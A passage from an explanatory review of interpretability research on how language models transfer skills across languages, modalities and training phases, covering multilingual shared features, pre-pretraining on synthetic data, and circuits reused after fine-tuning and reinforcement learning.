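The researchers also expected languages with more training text to provide the most useful directions. In one model whose training data they could examine, some languages did act as hubs, meaning that their directions worked well on other languages and other languages' directions worked well on them. How strongly a language acted as a hub correlated with its grammatical similarity to the other languages, at 0.59 to 0.85. The correlation with the amount of training text was about 0.2 for two constructions but 0.72 for the third, the gender of pronouns.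 All of these correlations are very uncertain because each comparison included only 7 to 13 languages.

### Code, images and sounds

If the middle layers work with meanings, they might treat a picture of a duck much like the word "duck". *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) argues that models do represent different kinds of input in a common space. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from all the senses.

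They first showed that inputs with similar meanings have similar activations. The activations for an English sentence were closer to those for its Chinese translation than to those for unrelated Chinese sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The same was true of images and their captions, and of sounds and their labels.

To test whether models use this similarity, Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama-3's activations for the English words "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's activations while it continued a text in Spanish or Chinese. This changed the sentiment of the text about as well as using the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words did.

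Python's range function takes either an end point alone, as in range(n), or a start and an end, as in range(0, n). Wu and colleagues found 159 places where a program used the short form. Adding the vector for "start" minus the vector for "end" at the opening parenthesis made Llama-2 write the long form in up to 67% of those places.

For images, the researchers showed a model called Chameleon a picture with two colors and replaced its activations for one of them with a vector derived from the English word for a third color. They counted a trial as a success only if the model named both the new color and the unaltered one, which rules out a general tendency to repeat the inserted word. At the best layer, the replacement succeeded in over 80% of 48 trials.

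The most telling test used sums such as "4=1+", which Llama-3 was about to complete with 3. The researchers used English number words to push the model toward 2 instead. At the most effective strength, in more than 90% of such sums, the model wrote the smaller number and then added "+1", which made the equation true. The inserted number had entered the calculation rather than just changing the next token.

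All these percentages come from the best layer or strength that Wu and colleagues tried, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether training on text makes a model better with images. Wu and colleagues mention that developers commonly build models for images and sound on top of a trained language model, so images may end up near the matching words because the model learned the words first.

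### Whether the middle layers are neutral or English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that the shared space is centered on English. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. The table shows how often it did for Mandarin.

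| Model | Mandarin words that first appeared in English |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 41% |

Aya, which was trained on the most languages, had the lowest figure. The English versions were mostly of nouns and verbs. In Llama and Aya, words such as articles and prepositions rarely appeared in English first.

The logit lens alone can't show whether a model translates text into English or uses concepts shared between languages. It describes an activation only as a token from the vocabulary, and nearly every word in the vocabulary belongs to some language. Even a language-neutral concept of a flower would have a nearest word, and in a model trained mainly on English that word would probably be "flower". Wendler and colleagues interpreted their results in roughly this way, concluding that the middle layers use concepts biased toward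 English, not that the model first translates everything into English.

Experiments on other models suggest that the bias toward English comes from the training data. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, Wu and colleagues found that the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the input was English. In BLOOM, whose training data was fairly balanced, the middle layers were not closer to any one language, yet translations still had similar activations, so a common space doesn't need a dominant language.

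Schut and colleagues' steering experiments give a stronger argument that the shared space is not neutral between languages. They added vectors that push a model toward a topic, such as animals, while it wrote in a language other than English. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than those computed from sentences in the output language. If the space were neutral, the source language should hardly matter. But these models were also trained on more English than any other language, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of the same concept. English had no clear advantage in Wu and colleagues' experiment with sentiment, which also suggests that the effect depends on what one steers.

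In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for large size responded to text in several languages but had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. This combines the two positions fairly well, since the features serve many languages but English is the default for output.

The two sides of this dispute predict different patterns of transfer. If the middle layers are neutral, training in French should help English about as much as training in English helps French. If they lean toward English, skills learned in English should transfer more easily than skills learned in other languages. The hubs that Boguraev and colleagues found fit the first prediction slightly better, because languages that were good sources of directions were usually good recipients too. But this evidence is about directions that work in two languages, which is different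 from a skill learned in one language and used in the other.

### Whether shared features explain transfer

Some behaviors clearly spread between languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found that training a model in one language to produce less toxic text also made its output less toxic in other languages. Brinkmann and colleagues cite this result and suggest that shared features help explain it. This is plausible, because if training changes how the middle layers handle an insult, and all languages use those layers, the change should appear in every language.

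However, nearly all the evidence above comes from interventions in models that were already trained. It covers the first two steps of the argument for a shared circuit, but doesn't show that the shared features predict which languages will benefit from training in another language, or that blocking changes to those features would prevent the benefit. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier research on translation systems for mostly examining representations in isolation, with less attention to their role in transfer.

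Such a test would have to account for several rival explanations. According to *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), how well a model aligns two languages depends on their similarity, their shared tokens and the training signal. Boguraev and colleagues found that similar grammar, shared tokens and related vocabulary tend to occur together. If training in Spanish helped Italian more than Korean, the cause could be shared grammatical features or the many words that Spanish and Italian spell almost alike. Shared tokens can't fully explain the directions themselves, which also worked between languages with different scripts.

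Tikhonov and Ryabinin (2021), in *It's All in the Heads*, came closer to testing transfer. They trained a simple classifier to decide which noun a pronoun refers to, using only a model's attention weights, and applied it to languages it had not been trained on. The same small set of attention heads provided most of the performance in six languages. But with multilingual BERT, one of their two models, classifiers averaged only 50% to 54% in new languages, where guessing would give 50%, so there was little transfer in that model for the shared heads to explain.

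A better test could use invented facts, such as the birthplace of a person who doesn't exist, because the model could not have already learned them in another language. Researchers would train a model on these facts in English only and measure how many it could state in other languages. They would then repeat the training with the shared features held fixed, and again with other features held fixed as a control. If holding the shared features fixed still let the model learn the facts in English but stopped it from stating them in other languages, that would be direct evidence that the shared features cause the transfer.

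### Where transfer between languages can fail

Some evidence suggests that what a model can recall depends on the language of the question. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models answered questions better in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested. Llama and Mistral models mostly did too. The paper describes the models as "locally monolingual", meaning they depend on the input language for internal processing as well as for wording. Translation could also explain part of the gap, for instance if a local name is harder to recognize in its English form.

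Schut and colleagues found more sharing when they tested models on capital cities. The models stored these facts in similar layers whatever the language. The researchers also mixed the activations for the same question in two languages, such as Dutch and English:

mixture = α h_Dutch + (1 − α) h_English

As α went from 0 to 1, accuracy stayed between the model's accuracies in the two languages, as expected if both activations contain the same fact plus a separate signal for the language.

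The two results may differ because capitals appear in training text in every major language, so a model could learn each one several times. Finding them in the same layers doesn't show that a fact learned only in English becomes available in Dutch.

Under the three-stage account, a model that can state a fact in English but not in Korean may fail to recognize the Korean name, fail to recall the fact from it, or fail to put the answer into Korean. Patching activations from the English prompt into the Korean one should identify which step fails.

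| Step that fails in Korean | Effect of inserting the subject from the English prompt | Effect of inserting the recalled answer from the English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the name | Corrects the answer | Corrects the answer |
| Recalling the fact | None | Corrects the answer |
| Writing the answer | None | None |

The subject's activation has to come from a layer before the model recalls the fact. Otherwise the patch may just carry over the answer, as may have happened in the repairs of failed sums.

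There is some evidence of failure at the first step, though it concerns refusals rather than facts. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) found that models use much the same internal signal to refuse harmful requests in many languages, but often fail to distinguish harmful from harmless requests outside English. A model that can't add numbers written in Italian may have a similar problem if the words never reach its addition circuit in a usable form.

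A model can also fail at the last step, by recalling a fact but answering in the wrong language. When Schut and colleagues mixed German and English activations, Llama-3.1-70B was more likely to answer in English. They also mention that models often continue in English when prompted in another language. A test that accepts only German answers would count a correct English answer as ignorance of the fact.

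The remedy depends on which step fails. If a model can't recognize the Korean names, more training on facts in English would do little, but training on ordinary Korean text might let it use many facts it has already learned.

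## Training on one kind of data and tracing what carries over to another

Most of the evidence for concepts shared between languages came from finished models, so it couldn't show whether training on one language had improved the parts used for another. Researchers can test for this kind of transfer by controlling the order of training. They train one model on task A and then on task B, and compare it with a model trained only on B. Between the two phases, they can also reset some of the weights to random values. If the benefit of training on A disappears when they reset the attention weights but not when they reset the MLP weights, the attention weights carried it.

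Pre-pretraining suits this kind of experiment because the first phase can use artificial data with no words or facts. A later gain on English then can't come from overlapping data, vocabulary or facts. The main remaining explanations are that the model uses the same circuit for both kinds of data and that the first phase gives it a better starting point for learning English.

### Brackets before English

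In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues trained models on strings of brackets and then on English web text. In some strings the brackets were nested, so the last one opened had to close first, as in ( [ ] ). In others they could cross, as in ( [ ) ], as long as each type balanced on its own. The crossing version is called k-Shuffle Dyck, where k is the number of bracket types. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to keep track of which brackets are still open. Predicting English requires similar tracking when a long phrase separates a subject from its verb.

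The table shows the loss on English for models with 160 million parameters after about 665 million tokens of English. Lower is better, and the reported uncertainty is about 0.015.

| First phase | Example | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.780 |
| Random numbers | | 3.798 |
| A sequence and its copy | 1 2 3 1 2 3 | 3.792 |
| Nested brackets, one type | ( ) | 3.760 |
| Other English web text | | 3.754 |
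| Nested brackets, many types | ( [ ] ) | 3.743 |
| Crossing brackets, many types | ( [ ) ] | 3.741 |

Training on random numbers first made the later loss slightly worse, so not just any first phase helps. The two best languages led to almost the same loss, but the one with crossing brackets needed only half as many training steps to reach it. Training longer on brackets eventually became harmful.

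To make the comparison fair, Hu and colleagues gave the three bracket languages the same distribution of nesting depths and used 128 symbols in every language except the one with a single bracket type. They also tested whether the benefit came from simple statistics, such as how often one symbol follows another. They generated imitation data that matched the frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples in the crossing brackets but ignored the rule that every bracket must close. The closer imitations worked better, but all three worked less well than the real strings, so the rule contributed something that short-range statistics did not.

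The benefit also appeared in a model with 1 billion parameters. Trained only on English, the model used 1.63 billion tokens. When it first trained on about 0.03 billion tokens of brackets, it reached the same loss with 1.10 billion tokens in total, which is 33% fewer, or a reduction of about 17 tokens for each bracket token.

To trace what carried over, Hu and colleagues removed attention heads step by step after the bracket phase, keeping the loss on brackets as low as they could, until half the heads were left. They then trained the complete model on English. Afterwards, they tested the selected half by replacing the output of each head outside that half with its average. The selected half did better on English than random sets of the same size and the other half of the heads, but worse than the full network.

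The heads that mattered for brackets also mattered later for English. This is stronger evidence of transfer than an overlap between two circuits alone, because the researchers know which task the model learned first. But the test doesn't show that these heads are the reason the model needed less English training. Bracket training may have left them with stronger outputs that the model then used for other purposes when it learned English. Resetting only those heads before the English phase would be a more direct test.

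One result is hard to explain as simple reuse. The researchers also used BLiMP, a test in which a model should give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. When only the bracket heads remained, scores fell much more on morphology, which concerns the forms of words, than on syntax and meaning. The heads most important for morphology therefore seem to lie outside the selected half, yet the bracket phase had improved morphology too. Perhaps the bracket heads took over some of the tracking of sentence structure, which left other heads free to learn word forms. If so, a task can benefit from training on another task without relying much on the parts they share, and a list of shared parts would not predict the gain.

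### A new rule in every sequence

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used data in which each sequence follows its own rule, unlike bracket sequences, which all follow the same one. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the states of its neighbors. The grid had 12 × 12 cells with ten possible states, and a small neural network with random weights determined how each cell changed. The researchers cut each grid into 2 × 2 patches, turned every patch into a token, and wrote out one grid after another. The language model was trained to predict the next token, and because the rule was new each time, it had to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

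A first phase of 164 million such tokens lowered perplexity by about 4% to 6% in the main comparisons on web text, mathematics and code. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Models with this first phase also reached the ordinary model's final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. The gains appeared in models with up to 3 billion parameters, and a first phase of 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text did not match them.

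Lee and colleagues then reset different groups of weights between the two phases. Resetting the attention weights hurt performance the most, whether the second phase was web text or code. Keeping the MLP weights and the normalization weights, which rescale activations, was worse than resetting them for web text and made almost no difference for code. This is likely because attention had learned general ways to follow relations in a sequence, while the MLP blocks had learned details of the grids that were useless for text.

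This division may not hold for every kind of artificial data. Jiang and colleagues used simple algorithms and formal languages, and found that the first phase left useful structure in both attention and MLP layers. In their experiments, the MLP layers were particularly important for natural language and the attention layers for code.

Lee and colleagues also looked for heads with the attention pattern of induction heads, using a threshold that only 1% of heads in untrained models exceed. Models trained only on automata had 22 times as many heads above this threshold, so roughly a fifth of their heads must have exceeded it. An untrained network is an easy baseline, though, and training on ordinary text also soon produces induction heads. The count shows that training on automata can produce this mechanism, but not that the mechanism caused the gain on text.

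The effect on reasoning tests was mostly small. After fine-tuning, a model with 1.6 billion parameters solved 37.9% of GSM8K problems in at least one of 32 attempts, compared with 36.6% without automata. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, did not rise significantly. On BigBench-Lite, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts per question, but fell slightly, from 15.4% to 15.0%, with one.

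### Whether a better starting point explains the gain

Training on automata might help just by giving the weights a better size or arrangement for learning. Lee and colleagues tested this with two ways of setting the initial weights without training on automata. One used random weights that matched some simple statistics of the automata-trained weights. The other, called mimetic initialization, adjusted random attention weights to produce patterns typical of trained transformers. The table shows the perplexity of models with 400 million parameters after training on web text.

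| Starting weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random | 17.83 |
| Random, with statistics from the automata-trained model | 17.77 |
| Mimetic initialization | 17.81 |
| Trained on automata | 16.32 |

The statistics account for only 0.06 of the 1.51-point improvement, or about 4%. This looks like strong evidence that the model learned something specific from the automata.

However, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, found that the gain depends heavily on the spread of the random token vectors with which text training begins. They repeated one of the automata experiments and obtained a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. When they reduced the spread from 1 to 0.02 and changed nothing else, the ordinary model improved by 9.0%, and the model trained on automata was no longer better. They did not look for the best amount of automata training under the new setting,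 but the result shows that the original comparison had used a weak baseline.

Further experiments used models with 336 million parameters and the best starting weights for each method. Training first on brackets or automata still helped when the model then saw only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage had disappeared by 1 billion tokens. This would make sense if text teaches the same mechanisms, so that learning them in advance helps only until a model trained only on text catches up. The gains with little text are better evidence of transfer than the larger gains measured with poorly chosen starting weights.

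Pre-pretraining did worse when the first phase used part of a fixed computing budget. In these comparisons, ordinary text always gave a validation loss at least as low. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, repeated passes over the same text beat every artificial first phase. A model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens gained nothing from training on brackets or automata first.

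Stern and colleagues also tracked how well models still predicted the artificial data. Performance began to fall as soon as text training started, even when the first phase had used computer code, which shares many tokens with English. Mixing the same artificial data into every batch preserved the skill but did not significantly improve the loss on text. They take this as a sign that text training gradually overwrites what the first phase taught. Hu and colleagues found that the bracket heads were still important after English training, which suggests that some of what the first phase taught survives in another form. A head could keep a general ability to track open dependencies while losing the details needed to predict brackets.

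### Looking back rather than learning grammar

Researchers can also identify what carries over by comparing initial training phases that teach different skills. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. Hu and colleagues had suggested that training on brackets prepares a model for the hierarchical structure of sentences. If so, this training should reliably improve grammar scores.

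Across 12 combinations of model size and training text, training on crossing brackets raised the score on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, in nine, but the average gain was larger than its variation between checkpoints in only one. Another test measured how well a model predicts a list of nouns it has already seen in the same text. Training on brackets improved this in all 12 combinations, and the gain was larger than its variation in seven. Scores on ten general benchmarks also tended to rise, most of all on a test of predicting a passage's last word from earlier context.

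Yamaguchi and colleagues compared four artificial tasks using models with 3 billion parameters. The table shows average changes relative to a model trained without the first phase. The list recall test measures loss, so a negative number is an improvement.

| First phase | General benchmarks | List recall (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets | +1.3 points | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers that identify each pair | +0.9 points | −0.044 |
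| Cellular automata | +1.2 points | −0.082 |
| Removing repeated symbols | −7.2 points | +0.587 |

The three helpful tasks require the model to find a specific earlier position, such as the matching bracket or the same cell in the previous grid. Removing repeated symbols, as in turning 1 2 2 into 1 2, only requires it to track which symbols have already appeared. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learns long-range retrieval in the first phase.

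This reading is plausible, but it rests on four tasks, and one of them did so much damage that something else may have gone wrong. Copying also doesn't fit the explanation well, because it requires a model to retrieve specific earlier symbols, yet it didn't help in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

The benchmark gains lasted longer than Stern and colleagues' results would suggest. A 3-billion-parameter model trained first on brackets scored higher after 63 billion tokens of text than the ordinary model did after 84 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points. The two studies are hard to reconcile because Yamaguchi and colleagues measured benchmark scores and kept the method for setting the starting weights fixed, while Stern and colleagues relied mainly on loss. It isn't clear whether the gains would remain with a better choice of starting weights.

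### Logic before language

A first training phase could also teach something closer to reasoning. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a model on formal proofs built from 247 rules. One rule derives "Q" from the premises "if P then Q" and "P". Given the premises, the steps so far and the goal, the model had to write the next step. Each proof also appeared with its symbols renamed, so the model had to learn the form of the argument instead of memorizing particular symbols.

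Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of artificial data, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For the artificial data, they compared proofs with brackets and with a mixture of simple algorithms. They tested the models on 17 basic language tasks, including string editing, word forms and reading comprehension.

| First phase | Final accuracy on 17 tasks | Final perplexity |
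|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 11.183 |
| Simple algorithms | 76.8% | 11.088 |
| Brackets | 80.3% | 11.074 |
| Formal proofs | 87.4% | 11.074 |

The model trained on proofs reached 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the ordinary model. Proofs and brackets led to the same perplexity but very different accuracy, so overall loss can hide differences in particular skills. But each condition had only one full training run. The researchers also kept only tasks on which at least one model with an artificial first phase reached 80%, which could leave out tasks that only the ordinary model learned.

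Cheng and colleagues also examined the structure of the trained networks. In the model trained first on proofs, the activations in the middle and upper layers varied along fewer directions. This model also lost less accuracy when 40% of the weights were removed, with a drop of 14.4% of its original value, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary model. The first phase clearly had a lasting effect on the network, but the researchers did not identify a circuit that handled proofs and later handled language, so the compact structure could be a side effect of whatever improved the scores. They also did not test whether the model became better at reasoning in ordinary language.

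### One adder for numbers and variables

In the pre-pretraining experiments, the first phase clearly caused the later differences, because matching models trained without it did not show them. But the experiments link the benefit only to half the heads or to all the attention weights, and they used models that are small by current standards. None of them tracked a circuit with a known function from one task to another.

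In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) traced this kind of transfer in a much simpler setting. They trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and a single MLP block after the second. Some problems gave two numbers to add, such as 17 + 19. Others first assigned numbers to letters, such as f = 17, and then asked for a sum such as f + 19. Answers wrapped around after 58, so 40 + 30 gave 11.

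The model solves f + 19 in three steps:

1. In the first layer, the head at 17 attends to the letter before it, f, and records that letter. The head at the end of the problem collects the two items to add.
2. In the second layer, the head at the end matches the f in the sum with the recorded f and retrieves 17. It retrieves 19 directly.
3. The MLP block adds the two numbers.

The first two steps are a variation on the induction circuit. The third step is the same for letters and numbers. If v(a) is what the second attention layer writes for the number a, the MLP block receives approximately v(a) + v(b), whether or not the numbers came from letters. Exoo and colleagues ran this last part of the network alone on every pair of numbers, and it gave the right answer 99.94% of the time.

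The shared adder explains how the model generalizes. Once the lookup works for a letter, the model can use that letter in any sum the adder can compute. The researchers excluded about 30% of number pairs from training in every form and kept certain letters out of certain positions in the sum. The trained model scored 99.4% on the excluded pairs and 99.6% on letters in new positions.

Csordás and colleagues' networks learned two separate copies of addition, but each sum had its own input and output units. In this model, attention can bring a number from any position to the place where the model adds, always in the same form, so a second adder would be of little use.

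The order of learning also favored reuse. The model mastered direct sums within about 5,000 training steps. Accuracy on sums with letters rose sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as the lookup circuit formed, and the last letter positions followed around step 15,000. Exoo and colleagues analyzed this transition mathematically in a simplified model in which the adder and the first layer already worked. They showed that the next training step mainly strengthens the match between a letter in the sum and its assigned number, because with a working adder, retrieving the right number immediately makes the right answer more likely.

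The detailed analysis covers one training run of a tiny model, although a second run showed similar jumps in accuracy. Even here, the model could add nearly perfectly but could not solve sums with letters until it had also learned the lookup. In separate runs, the model needed to train on about one two-letter problem for every five direct sums before it could solve such problems reliably, and more practice at direct sums would not have removed that need.

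## Transfer after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start from a model that can already do many things fairly well. They may build new mechanisms or make better use of existing ones.

Training that strengthens a shared mechanism should help every task that uses it, while a new circuit helps other tasks only if the model learns to use it for them. Training may also change how often the model does something it could already do, such as checking a result. That habit could spread to almost any subject, including ones where it doesn't help.

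### The same circuit, working better

Fine-tuning a model on arithmetic can improve its performance on a task that involves no arithmetic. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-7B lists of what seven boxes contained ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and asked what was in one box. The original model was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%, while a version fine-tuned on chatbot conversations scored 67%, so not all fine-tuning helped.

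In the original model, 72 attention heads were enough to match the full model's accuracy. Some find the position of the right item in the list, others pass this position to the end of the prompt, and a third group uses it to fetch the object. Prakash and colleagues then kept only the same 72 heads active in the arithmetic models. These heads scored 72% to 73%, which was most of the full models' accuracy and higher than the full original model's. When the researchers searched for circuits in the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included most of the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

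To find out which step had improved, they patched activations between models. They ran the original and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied the outputs of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into the original. Because the prompt is the same, any change in the answer must come from a difference between the models. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised the original model's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy a lot.

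The fetching heads' output contains the answer, so the patch may simply have delivered the right object, as may have happened in the repairs of failed sums. The result for the position heads is better evidence that an earlier step had improved, because those heads act before the model retrieves the object. The experiments tested only box problems, so they don't show why practising arithmetic would strengthen either kind of head.

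### What reasoning training finds in the base model

Reasoning models write out a long solution before they answer, and they often stop partway to recheck a step or try another approach. Researchers call this backtracking, and it usually begins with a word like "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of this behavior in a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In distillation, a model is trained on a stronger model's answers, and this one had learned to reason that way.

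Both the base model and the reasoning model read the same solutions, which the reasoning model had written. For each model, Ward and colleagues computed

v = average activation shortly before backtracking − average activation over the solutions

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 would mean the same direction. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model's residual stream in layer 10 made it backtrack much more often. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. So the base model already represented something relevant, and reasoning training had connected it to backtracking.

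The vector did not directly make the word "wait" more likely, so it probably represents something more abstract. But it was active in many places where no backtracking followed, which suggests it is only one of several signals involved. Ward and colleagues studied one reasoning model and describe their result as an existence proof. If the signal responds to doubtful steps in any subject, backtracking learned from mathematics should carry over to other subjects.

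Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the whole difference between a base model and a reasoning model:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features on the reasoning model's sentences. Each feature stood for a kind of step, such as checking a result.
2. For each kind of step, they learned a vector that pushes the base model toward it.
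3. They let the base model write the solution. Wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the autoencoder chose a kind of step and the researchers added its vector to the base model's activations.

If the base model can already carry out these steps and has only to learn when to use them, this hybrid should do nearly as well as the reasoning model. The share of the gap it closes is

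recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Across three mathematics tests, average recovery was about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning. It was about 11% for the other five models, four of which were distilled and one of which combined both methods. The table gives some of the scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

| Base model | Reasoning training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
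|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

For the models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrid needed steering on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Steering in random directions made it perform worse than the base model. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

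This conclusion has three caveats. The reasoning model remains involved throughout, since it determines where the base model needs steering and what kind. With the two larger reinforcement-trained models, the hybrid closed only 50% to 60% of the gap on competition problems. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that low recovery for distilled models could mean the method failed to find the right vectors.

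On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model with 32 billion parameters scored slightly lower than the one with 7 billion. The base scores therefore probably depend partly on how a model responds to the prompt, and some of the gap may not reflect a difference in reasoning.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows how much the opening of a response can affect a model's score. On the same competition problems, the base model Olmo-3-7B scored 41.7% and a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75.1%. The trained version nearly always wrote "Okay" after its first blank line. The base model scored 77.7% when it continued from the trained model's openings, while the trained model scored only 43.7% when it continued from the base model's.

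Nearly all the improvement on this test therefore came from starting the answer in the right way. The base model had probably learned from its training text that solutions that open this way continue with careful reasoning. Training a model only to start this way could help in any subject where careful written reasoning helps, but it would not improve the model's underlying skill at arithmetic or algebra.

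### Evidence for new heads and new procedures

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, argue that reasoning training produces new specialized attention heads. They count a head as new if it belongs to the trained model's circuit but not to the base model's, and they find the circuits with EAP-IG. Distillation and other training on written solutions added many heads to the circuit, and most of them stayed. Reinforcement learning added few, and these came and went as the reward rose and fell, at least in a model that was already good at mathematics. In a weaker Llama model, it eventually added many more.

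Ablation gave mixed evidence that these heads are important. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing 5 to 10 of them lowered the score on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, from 26.6% to 16.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing such heads raised the score on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 53.3%. Each competition has only 30 problems, so these changes amount to three or four answers.

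The two circuits also came from different text, the base model's from openings like "To determine" and the reasoning model's from openings like "Okay, so I have this problem". Some of the heads that appear new may therefore be ones the base model would also use to continue text in the second style. Extracting the base model's circuit from the reasoning model's openings would help settle this.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can create something new in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They first trained a small transformer on strings of letters that change one step at a time according to fixed rules, such as "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a". They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a string to a single letter, rewarding only the right final letter. The hard problems required more steps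 than the model had room to write.

At first the model used single steps. Later it began to combine them, for example by turning "bae" into "a" in one step instead of two. The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Training the model to imitate the base model's successful solutions worked less well, because some of them contained invalid steps, which the model learned to copy.

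The new shortcuts appeared reliably only if the first phase of training had contained runs of several reductions in a row. They did not develop when the first phase contained about as many reductions but fewer such runs.

Abdulsalam and colleagues obtained a similar result with Qwen3-4B on a task that involved simplifying logical expressions. The model learned two shortcuts that the problems required and applied them correctly to new variables in all 42 test cases. In 7 of 9 cases, it also applied a related shortcut that it had never needed. The new procedure therefore transferred, although the researchers tested only a closely related shortcut. They examined the model's written steps, not its activations, so the results don't show whether it formed a new circuit.

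These results are compatible with the Olmo experiment. Olmo's base model could already solve most of the competition problems, so it only had to start in the right way. Abdulsalam and colleagues chose problems that the base model could hardly solve. The further the training problems are beyond the base model's abilities, the more of the gain should come from new procedures, which may not transfer as easily as a habit.

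*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that models share most of their features with their base models after either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. But a model can keep its features and use them in a different order, so comparing features alone can miss changes caused by training. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes broad changes in how models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters move between internal states as they reason. It also reports that imposing the trained models' pattern on base models improved their performance on hard problems.

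### How far gains in mathematics spread

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 reasoning models with the models they were trained from. Those trained by reinforcement learning generally improved outside mathematics as well, but those trained by supervised fine-tuning (imitating written solutions) often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

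The published models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one to imitate solutions written by a larger model and rewarded the other for correct answers.

| Test | Base | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
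| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

Both versions improved about equally at mathematics, science and planning, but only the reinforcement learning version improved at programming and conversation. The large jump in planning may partly reflect a better answer format, since the base score was so low. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, for example, the original model scored only 0.13 on MATH-500, largely because it did not present its answers in the required form.

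Supervised training also changed the model's word choices much more than reinforcement learning did. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, 158 tokens in the supervised model's response had changed rank compared with the base model's predictions, versus 14 in the reinforcement model's response. The supervised model's changed tokens included many instances of "Wait" and "Hmm", a pattern from its mathematics training that interfered with writing the email.

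Later work suggests that the contrast between supervised training and reinforcement learning depends on how the training is done. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the weak transfer from supervised training with the same short schedule but got a different result with longer training. It also cites a 2026 study by Hou and colleagues, in which the source and composition of the data changed the gap between the two methods. Some of the poor transfer may therefore come from the schedule and the data rather than from imitation itself. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved skills outside mathematics better than supervised training did but improved them only a little.

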